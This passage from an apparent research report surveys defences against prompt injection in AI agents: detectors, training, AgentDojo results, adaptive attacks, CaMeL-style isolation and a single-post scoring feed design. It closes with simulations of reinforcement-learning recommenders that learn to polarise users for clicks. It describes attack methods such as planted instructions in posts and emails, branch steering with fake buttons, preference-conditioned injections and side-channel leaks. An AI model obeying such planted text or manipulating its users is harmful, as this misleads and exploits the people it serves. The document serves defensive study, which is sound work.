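r = Φ_user × (1 − Φ_attack)

Φ_user is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and Φ_attack is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only when Φ_user is 1 and Φ_attack is 0. It gets zero both for obeying the attacker and for giving up halfway, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish these two mistakes.

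Training a model to resist injections can make an agent much less useful. In tests by He and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 completed 40% of ordinary tasks before any such training. It completed only 15–16% after fine-tuning on recorded actions, and 26–30% after reinforcement learning. The model probably learned to stop whenever a document contained anything that sounded like an order, as many harmless documents do.

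### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program that inspects text before the main model acts on it. Meta's PromptGuard and the similar PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google sells a proprietary detector called Model Armor.

Two other designs detect injections by their effect on a model. Data Sentinel gives a test model the untrusted text along with a trivial task, such as repeating a secret key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, something in the text probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the untrusted text probably prompted it, not the user's request.

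When a detector flags a possible injection in a tool's output, the software often discards the whole output. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard cut the average attack success rate from 33% to 10%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 26% of attacked runs, compared with 44% when it had no defence. If a digest agent fetched forty posts in one call, a single suspicious sentence could cause the software to discard all forty.

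False alarms matter more for an agent that reads a lot of text, because nearly all of it is harmless. Suppose a detector catches every injection and wrongly flags 1% of clean posts (an invented figure). If one post in 10,000 contains an injection, the detector will flag about 100 harmless posts for each real attack. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured on ordinary web pages, one in 124,000, it would flag about 1,240. The user of an attention-guarding agent would not see those posts and would have no easy way to know they were missing.

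### How researchers score a defence

Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a simulated environment released in 2024 and described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). An agent uses simulated tools to do office work, banking, travel booking or team messaging. AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations, and puts each injection where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Code then checks what changed, for instance whether the agent sent an email or moved money. This is more reliable than asking another language model to judge.

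Besides the attack success rate, researchers usually report two measures of usefulness. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and *benign utility* is its completion rate when there is no attack.

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it no longer works. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences on an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, singly and in combinations of up to four. With one combination of four, no ready-made attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, down from 80% without defences. In 30 of the 38 failed tasks, the defences had interfered with each other, for example when one removed text that another needed to approve an action.

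A simpler pair of defences, which marked the boundaries of outside text and restricted the available tools, let through 0.4% of attacks, and the agent completed 77.5% of its tasks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each combination, both the pair and the set of four let through 8%.

AgentDojo mostly tests whether injections make an agent take unauthorised actions, so a low attack success rate on it is weak evidence that the agent resists text-to-text attacks. An agent could refuse every unauthorised bank transfer and still let an attacker choose which post its user reads first.

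### One attempt and many

Test results also depend on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent obeys 1% of injections, the chance that it resists 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 300 attempts the chance is 95%. If developers cut the share of injections the agent obeys to 0.1%, the attacker's chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%.

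Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight. The formula for independent attempts can therefore greatly overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker, although 78.6% is still a very bad result.

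The many-attempt success rate matters most when an attacker targets a particular person, because the attacker can keep sending emails and needs only one to work. Someone promoting a product can do well with a low single-attempt success rate if enough agents read their post.

### Attackers who adapt

Most designers had tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that such tests show little about how a defence handles new attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, tries an attack, and uses the result to improve it. The researchers automated this process in several ways, including by training a language model with reinforcement learning to write attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

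Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the other two targeted jailbreaks. The automated attacks on the ten had these results:

| Defence | Type | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% success |
| Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% success for each |
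| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden test | 76% success, or 95% with full knowledge of the design |

Ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

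The test of Data Sentinel is the most relevant to a feed. The model was supposed to classify text, for example as positive or negative in tone, but the attack made it classify the text by a different standard. It did the attacker's classification with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. An agent that classifies posts before ranking them could fail in the same way, without making any tool call.

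These percentages don't estimate the danger from an average web page. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests their search had access to the detector's confidence scores. They also warn against ranking the defences by these results, because the tests differed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most of those planted on the web so far.

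### Competitions and automated attacks in 2026

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a large public competition in indirect injection. Gray Swan AI, a security company, led the work with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government bodies that test AI models. According to Hofer and colleagues, the results show that agents remain vulnerable across model families, but attacks do not carry over easily between open-weight models and the leading commercial ones.

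Their own experiments support the same conclusion. They compared two automated attacks on 80 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal. One used the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens, and the other had a second language model write plausible text and revise it after each failure. On Qwen3-4B, the first succeeded 24.1% of the time and the second 45.2%, so an attacker doesn't need access to a model's internals. On GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, the second succeeded about 5% of the time.

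Hofer and colleagues also report that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded within four attempts in 30% of cases. Four attempts with a 5% chance of success each could not succeed in more than 20% of cases, so the two figures may not cover the same set of attacks. GPT-5 was still much harder to hijack than the small models, and attacks developed on the small models failed against it. An attacker would have needed to develop attacks on GPT-5 itself, which is only a modest obstacle because anyone can buy access to the model.

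### Why variety matters in training attacks

Developers now use automated attackers to hijack a model thousands of times, then train the model on the attacks that worked. A study by He et al. found that using a more successful attacker can produce a worse defence.

Researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of task and attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 69% and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection to resist injections, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under the attack that worked best against it, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obeyed the injections 47.5% of the time, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's obeyed them 27.5% of the time.

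The larger collection also gave the worse result in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the test was small, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. It was also unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked.

He and colleagues think the programs kept reusing a few tricks. Both programs had rewards for variety, but these measured differences in wording, and an attack program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by the method they use to divert the agent. It then gives the attack program an additional reward

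r = Φ_attack × (1 − E)

where E runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the methods already in the collection explain the new attack. A failed attack earns nothing here, and neither does a successful one that only repeats a known method.

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. The training method scores individual tokens by comparing how likely they are when the model is told to ignore the injection with how likely they are when it is told to obey it. This gives the agent more detailed feedback than a single score at the end.

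The results were much better than those of earlier training methods. An automated search made up to 248 attempts on each of the 40 tasks:

| Model | Before PIPETTE | With another trained defence | With PIPETTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | n/a | 10% |

GPT-OSS-20B already had OpenAI's instruction hierarchy when the search hijacked it on 92.5% of the tasks. Training with PIPETTE barely affected ordinary work. Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.8% of clean tasks before the training and 92.8% after it.

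It is too early to say whether PIPETTE would withstand the kind of attacks Nasr and colleagues used against earlier defenses. Meta SecAlign let through only 12.5% of attacks in He and colleagues' tests, but 96% in Nasr and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and tasks, and He and colleagues' attacks were written by a small model (4 billion parameters) that was given no instructions aimed at PIPETTE. Stronger attackers, or a few hundred people competing for a prize, might succeed much more often.

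### The laboratories' latest figures

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish injection results for their models, but their testing methods differ. The table combines figures from several reports. "Safeguards" are extra checks the company runs around the model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
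| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

The Opus 4.6 results date from February 2026. VentureBeat also reported the coding results for Opus 4.8, which came from an adaptive automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Opus 4.8 did worse in a browser, with a headline figure of 31% before safeguards. The Decoder reported a browser figure of zero across 129 scenarios for its successor, Opus 5. By the rule of thumb from the email challenge, no failures in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

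Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the document. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's figures come from an August update on its GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that the company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it play against other models. GPT-Red's direct attacks, written as the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in emails, web pages or files, succeeded about 75 times as often. They succeeded slightly less often against two sister models, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

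The clearest figure for Google's models comes from a comparison that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in early 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, reports that within 100 attempts, attackers succeeded in 75.6% of cases against the most vulnerable Gemini model and in 4.8% against Mythos Preview. Because both models faced the same benchmark, this gap is more informative than one between two companies' internal tests. It shows that developers can do a lot about injection and that, at least then, some had done much more than others.

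### Lower rates without a guarantee

In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view the same month. The falling rates are consistent with both views. Training gives a model a strong tendency to resist injections, but not the guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database, and Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in a test doesn't prove it is unbreakable.

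A low rate of successful injections may be acceptable for some purposes, just as people still use email although filters don't stop all spam. Whether occasional hijacks would be acceptable in an attention-guarding agent depends on how many there would be. The earlier illustration, with 10 million users and one injection in 10,000 items, gave 300,000 encounters with an injection every day. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, about 11,000 of these would succeed. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts is roughly 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent, which would mean about 400 hijacks a day. Both rates come from determined attackers, so ordinary planted text would probably succeed less often.

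Attacks that change only a digest or a ranking may be harder to train away than the ones in these tests. Reinforcement learning needs a value for Φ_attack in every run. Code can easily check whether the agent sent an email or moved money, but it can't easily check whether a digest opened with the plant sale because the seller asked for that or because the sale was the most useful item of the day.

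## Can system design limit what a hijacked agent does?

Developers can also assume that some injections will get past the model, and build the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little damage. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Such designs work well against theft and unauthorised actions, but they do much less to limit what an agent tells its user, unless the developer removes much of what the agent was meant to do.

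### Permissions, sandboxes and approvals

The oldest rule is least privilege: giving a program only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. A defence called Progent applies this rule by checking every tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and can update along the way. Its developers reported that it cut attack success on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

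*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a small open-weight model and found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A second attack, which disguised the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step to trick the model that writes the rules, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But this was one hand-written attack on a weak model, and the disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and required about 15 times as many model calls.

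A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a system that puts a similar check in the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or a network connection. Argus compares these operations with the user's request and stops only the offending process, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. It blocked an average of 74% of attacks, ranging from 61% to 100% depending on the model.

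Developers can also have the agent ask for the user's approval before it acts. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, expects this to fail because people will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Even a careful user can miss something, such as stolen data that an attacker hides in an outgoing email as invisible characters, an example Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention. Asking for approval makes little sense for a feed, because the user would have to read every post to approve it.

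Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these measures into a rule of thumb. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should operate under human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property is broader because it includes harmful actions that don't leak data.

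An attention-guarding agent has the first two properties by design, so under this rule it should not post, send messages or open arbitrary addresses. Even reading other pages is a problem, because the agent's choice of addresses can reveal private data. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. A similar restriction at Anthropic did not stop Claude from spelling out its user's name by following links.

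### A quarantined model

Willison's 2023 proposal splits the assistant into two models. A *privileged* model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes information between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. It then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display `$VAR2`. The privileged model handles the email and its summary only by variable name, so an instruction in the email cannot reach it.

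Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, because a word from a fixed list can't contain an injection.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also had a flaw he missed, since the attacker can't choose the tool but may be able to choose its input.

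### One request through CaMeL

In 2025 a group led from Google DeepMind closed that hole with CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the system using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

The privileged model reads this request and nothing else, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. In simplified form:

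```
message = last_email()
address = quarantined(message, "Bob's address", type=Email)
send(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program.

1. It fetches the email and labels `message` as untrusted, because a stranger could have written it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and extracts an address. The interpreter accepts the answer only if it has the form of an email address. It labels `address` as untrusted too, because the address came from `message`.
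3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy for that tool, which says that the recipient must be someone the user trusts. If the address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter asks the user.

If the email contains a planted sentence that gives the attacker's address as Bob's, the quarantined model may well return that address. The 2023 design would then send the reminder to the attacker, while CaMeL would stop at the third step. A planted instruction to forward the whole inbox would have no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable.

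Willison called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI. Its guarantees depend on policies that someone has to write and maintain, not on a model recognising an attack. The third step also relies again on a user who may click "OK" out of fatigue.

### How much work still gets done

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens. (Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper.)

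CaMeL also did well against attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only the last version's success or failure as feedback. On one model, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a detector, from zero to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in the ordinary work the agent completed.

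CaMeL is safe because it writes the program in advance, but this also makes it useless for many tasks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, such as shopping on a site that asks the customer to log in first.

| Defence on AgentDyn | Attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
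|---|---:|---:|
| None (GPT-4o) | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Progent (GPT-4o) | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT (GPT-4o) | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | 0% | 0% |
| Meta SecAlign (a trained 70-billion-parameter model) | 9.0% | 55.0% |

In AgentDyn's main comparison, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models. DRIFT, which plans ahead but lets a second model approve changes to the plan, preserved more of the agent's usefulness. Li and colleagues conclude that training the model may be the more practical defence, but the attacks in AgentDyn were fixed and fairly weak. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 96% success rate that Nasr and colleagues achieved against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection.

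Some of the lost usefulness comes from poor engineering. Chen and colleagues stacked four defences on an agent, which then completed 5% of its tasks. They raised this to 35% by repairing how the defences passed information to one another. They then turned such repairs into rules and gave them to a coding agent, which fixed six other combinations of defences. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 85.4% to 100%, and no attack succeeded.

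CaMeL suits a feed better than it suits shopping, because a feed's steps are the same every day (fetch the posts, judge them, sort them, show them) and a program written in advance can cover them. An agent that explores the web for its user would run into the AgentDyn problem.

### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, a technique that dates back to the 1970s. Every piece of data carries labels for its *integrity* (who could have influenced it) and its *confidentiality* (who may see it). Anything computed from the data inherits the labels. If trusted data have integrity 1 and a stranger's text has integrity 0, a result *y* computed from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has

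I(y) = min(I(x₁), …, I(xₙ))

so one untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted. The software then refuses any sensitive action that depends on a value with integrity 0, unless the user approves it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that tracks such labels while the agent runs and can hide selected information from the model. The paper reports that FIDES completed a wide range of AgentDojo's tasks securely, with a modest loss of usefulness.

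Labels miss information that leaks through the program's behaviour. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that fetches a harmless page as many times as a secret number. No single request contains the number, but anyone with the server's log can learn it by counting the requests. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends these designs to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such an agent can't know in advance what will appear, so the trusted model writes a plan with a branch for each situation it expects. A planted command still can't add a step to the plan, but an attacker can use a fake button to send the agent down an existing branch that is bad for the user. This attack is called *branch steering*.

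Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that branch steering succeeded in 87.8% of cases against the branching design and 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so the design barely helped. Their own system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. With COBRA, attack success fell to zero, and the agent still completed 97% of its ordinary tasks. Feeds carry the same risk, since an attacker who controls what an agent sees may not need to give it any orders.

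### A slanted digest breaks no rule

The neighbourhood digest would also be a short program in CaMeL:

```
posts = fetch_posts()
digest = quarantined(posts, "a five-line digest")
show(digest)
```

The plant seller's sentence reaches the quarantined model along with the other thirty-nine posts, and the digest opens with the plant sale. The interpreter runs exactly the three lines the trusted model wrote, nothing leaves the user's account, and no policy is violated.

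CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to protect against such text-to-text attacks, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who add that this gap will grow as agents write more of the text that people act on. Meta says that its rule doesn't cover "misinformation in the agent's response", which it counts among the less serious results of injection. That ranking is reasonable for an email assistant, but the rule leaves out the main danger for an agent whose whole job is to tell someone what deserves their attention.

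Willison warned in 2023 that a quarantined model could still persuade its user to copy private data to an attacker's website, because these models are best at producing convincing language. In his design, the controller keeps the summary of an untrusted email from the privileged model but shows it to the user.

Stricter labels would not help, although this argument is the report's own and not from the sources. The digest depends on strangers' posts, so the interpreter already labels it integrity 0. If a policy required integrity 1 for anything on the user's screen, the user would never see a digest.

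Tallam and Miller propose an extra check that scans each answer for suspicious links, echoed commands and contradictions with the task. It might catch a summary that tells the user to forward a file, but a digest that opens with a real plant sale would contain nothing for it to flag.

We can learn little about this from the benchmarks. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the small model never obeyed an injection in the office tasks, even with no defence. In the run they describe, it read a planted order in a calendar entry, ignored it and correctly listed the day's appointments. They suspect that models stay in "answer-mode" when the job is to read and summarise. That's mildly encouraging, but the planted order was to send a security code to a stranger, rather than to leave out an appointment.

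### A feed agent that reads one post at a time

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, list prompt injection among four research hurdles for their proposal, and think none looks prohibitive. Existing designs give some support to that view for the ranking itself.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through two similar cases, a program that recommends products from their reviews and one that ranks job applicants. In both, a separate model call reads each review or résumé alone and returns only scores or fixed categories, which ordinary software then combines. An injection in a résumé can still raise that applicant's score, but no higher than a very good résumé could, and it can't change other applicants' scores.

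The author adapted the following version for a feed and came up with the example and the conclusions from it. Nobody has tested this version.

1. Ordinary software fetches the posts and removes any text that the user would not be able to see.
2. For each post, a fresh model call reads the user's preferences and that post alone. It returns a whole number from 0 to 10. The software discards any other answer and gives the post a 0.
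3. Ordinary software sorts the posts by score and shows the top five in their authors' own words, with names and links.
4. Under each post, the software fills in a fixed sentence, such as "Scored 9 out of 10 for your interest in local news". No model writes it.
5. No text from a post goes into the agent's memory. The user model changes only when the user edits it or types a new preference.

Suppose there are ten posts, and the plant seller adds a sentence telling AI systems to score the sale 10 and everything else 0. In the worst case, the model assigns those scores.

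| Post | Clean score | Clean place | Score with injection | Place with injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Road closure | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| New bus times | 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Council vote | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| School fair | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Library talk | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Lost cat | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| **Plant sale** | **3** | **7** | **10** | **1** |
| Flat to let | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Café opening | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
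| Old joke | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first half of the seller's instruction works, but the second half has no effect because the call that reads it has no other posts to score, so the road closure keeps its score of 9. If one model had read all ten posts together, the same instruction could have buried the closure or made the agent tell the user that the road had reopened.

The limit holds for any set of posts. Let *xᵢ* be the text of post *i* and *u* the user's preferences. Then

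sᵢ = f(u, xᵢ)

placeᵢ = 1 + (number of posts *k* with sₖ > sᵢ)

with ties going to the older post. If an attacker changes only the text of post *j*, then only *sⱼ* changes, and any other post moves by at most one place. An attacker with *m* posts can move a rival by at most *m* places.

One place can still matter, because the library talk has dropped out of the top five. Somebody with five accounts could fill the whole feed. A quota would limit this, for instance by reserving three of the five places for people the user follows.

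The seller can't speak through the agent either, because the scoring call returns only a number and the explanation comes from a template. The seller can address the user in the post itself, but under the seller's own name, as in any feed. If a model wrote the explanations instead, even one that read a single post, the seller could get it to present the seller's message as the agent's own.

A subtler problem in step 2 is that an injection can refer to the user's preferences, because the scoring call reads them. A campaign could publish twenty versions of an advertisement, each with an instruction to score it 10 only if the user has a particular worry, such as crime or money. Users would then see the version that matched their worries, even though the campaign knew nothing about them.

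The developer can prevent this by keeping information about the user out of the scoring call. The model then rates each post on fixed questions, such as how much it concerns local news or how angry it sounds, and ordinary software multiplies the ratings by weights the user has set and adds them up. Platforms already use this kind of weighted sum, with different signals. An injection could still get a post top ratings for every quality that sounds desirable, but those ratings would be the same for all users.

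### What the safer feed gives up

The design protects a ranking by removing most of what makes a language model better than a ranking formula. In Lazar and colleagues' terms, the resulting system is a program that calls a model for one job and is no longer an agent.

A model that reads one post at a time can't compare posts, so it can't notice that two report the same event or that the second corrects the first. Its scores may also be inconsistent, because a post that gets a 7 on its own might have got a 6 next to a better one. Software can remove near-duplicates, but then posts affect one another again. If it kept the newest copy, an attacker could get a rival's post removed by republishing it.

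Scoring three hundred posts a day separately takes three hundred model calls, which raises the price. To save money in CaMeL, Tallam and Miller recommend putting many documents into one prompt for the quarantined model. In a feed, that would undo the protection of separate calls, because each post could then influence the scores of the others in its batch.

**Summaries.** The agent has to stop producing the five-line digest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same problem with résumés, where a secure ranking becomes vulnerable again when a model summarises the top candidates. They suggest having a trusted model write a template with gaps for details such as years of experience, which quarantined models fill from one résumé each. That suits facts with a standard form, but it's hard to see what template would fit a day of neighbourhood gossip. A feed could show a one-line summary of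 each post, clearly attributed to it, but an injection in the post would then control that line.

Showing sources lets users verify what they see, but not what the system left out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about product recommendations, where a cited review can support the product the system chose but doesn't show why it rejected the others. A feed agent could at least keep a list of everything it left out, with the scores, for the few people who would look.

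The scores measure how well a post fits what the user asked for, not whether it is true, so a well-written false post scores as well as a true one. The company that supplies the candidate posts can also leave out any it likes before the first call.

Conversation is probably the biggest loss. A privileged model could safely talk with users about their preferences and help them change the weights, since it never reads a post. But it couldn't tell them what the neighbours think of the council vote, because it would have to read the neighbours' posts. A separate quarantined model could answer, without access to the user model or to memory, and the software could mark its replies as based on strangers' text. But the user would then be talking to a model that any of those strangers might have hijacked.

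## How could a reinforcement-learning recommender manipulate its users, and how much do feeds change people?

An ordinary recommender does not follow instructions it finds in posts, so a stranger can't hijack it with injected text. But it might learn to change its users without any attacker. If developers use reinforcement learning to train it to collect clicks over weeks or months, it may get more clicks by making people angrier, more partisan or easier to predict. Researchers have shown this in simulations, with users they designed to be changeable. Experiments on real feeds have mostly found small effects on what people think, but those feeds seem to rank posts mainly by methods other than reinforcement learning.

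### Why counting future clicks can favour changing the user

A recommender that optimises one step at a time shows whatever the user is most likely to click on next. A reinforcement-learning recommender maximises a total over many steps, often written as

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step *t*, such as a click, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

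In an invented example, a recommender can show either varied or provocative content. Varied content earns 0.5 clicks per step on average and leaves the user unchanged. Provocative content earns only 0.4 at first, but it changes the user, who then clicks on it at a rate of 0.8. A one-step optimiser chooses variety, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. Over ten steps, with every click counting equally, the totals are

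variety: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

provocation: 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6

Provocation is already ahead after two steps, by 1.2 to 1.0. Over an endless series, it wins whenever γ is above 0.25.

The recommender has a record of each user's recent clicks, and it can learn from many users that showing a few unpopular, provocative items tends to lead to more clicks later. It can learn this without any concept of an opinion.

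The example assumes that the user stays. If each provocative step also carried a 10% chance that the user would quit for good, provocation would earn only about 4.8 clicks over ten steps, fewer than variety would. A system that maximizes long-term clicks therefore also has an incentive not to drive people away.

A one-step optimiser has no incentive to provoke the user, but it still has an incentive to exploit a user who is already provoked. If an election campaign made the same person angry, the optimiser would switch to provocative content, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

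### Simulated users who can be changed

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience more predictable. It could make its audience more predictable by changing what people like or, without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the people it predicts badly.

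They also found that training a system to maximize only immediate reward does not reliably hide this incentive from it. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to defect or cooperate. Defecting always gave 0.5 more immediate reward, while cooperating raised the next reward by 1. An agent trained to ignore future rewards should defect, and agents with ordinary training did. But when the researchers trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the agents often learned to cooperate.

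Platforms may do something similar when they run several versions of a feed and keep the one with the most engagement. If the comparison lasts for months, it could favour a version that changes its users, even if every version is optimised only one step ahead. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a real platform.

The researchers simulated a news service in which showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With the copy-the-best training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests also drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60%, so weaker recommenders apparently hadn't learned to exploit the drift. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation and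 that the training only made it faster or larger.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a more deliberate-looking strategy. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

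The recommender learned a strategy with three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the series, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their preferences.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing articles and collected the additional clicks.

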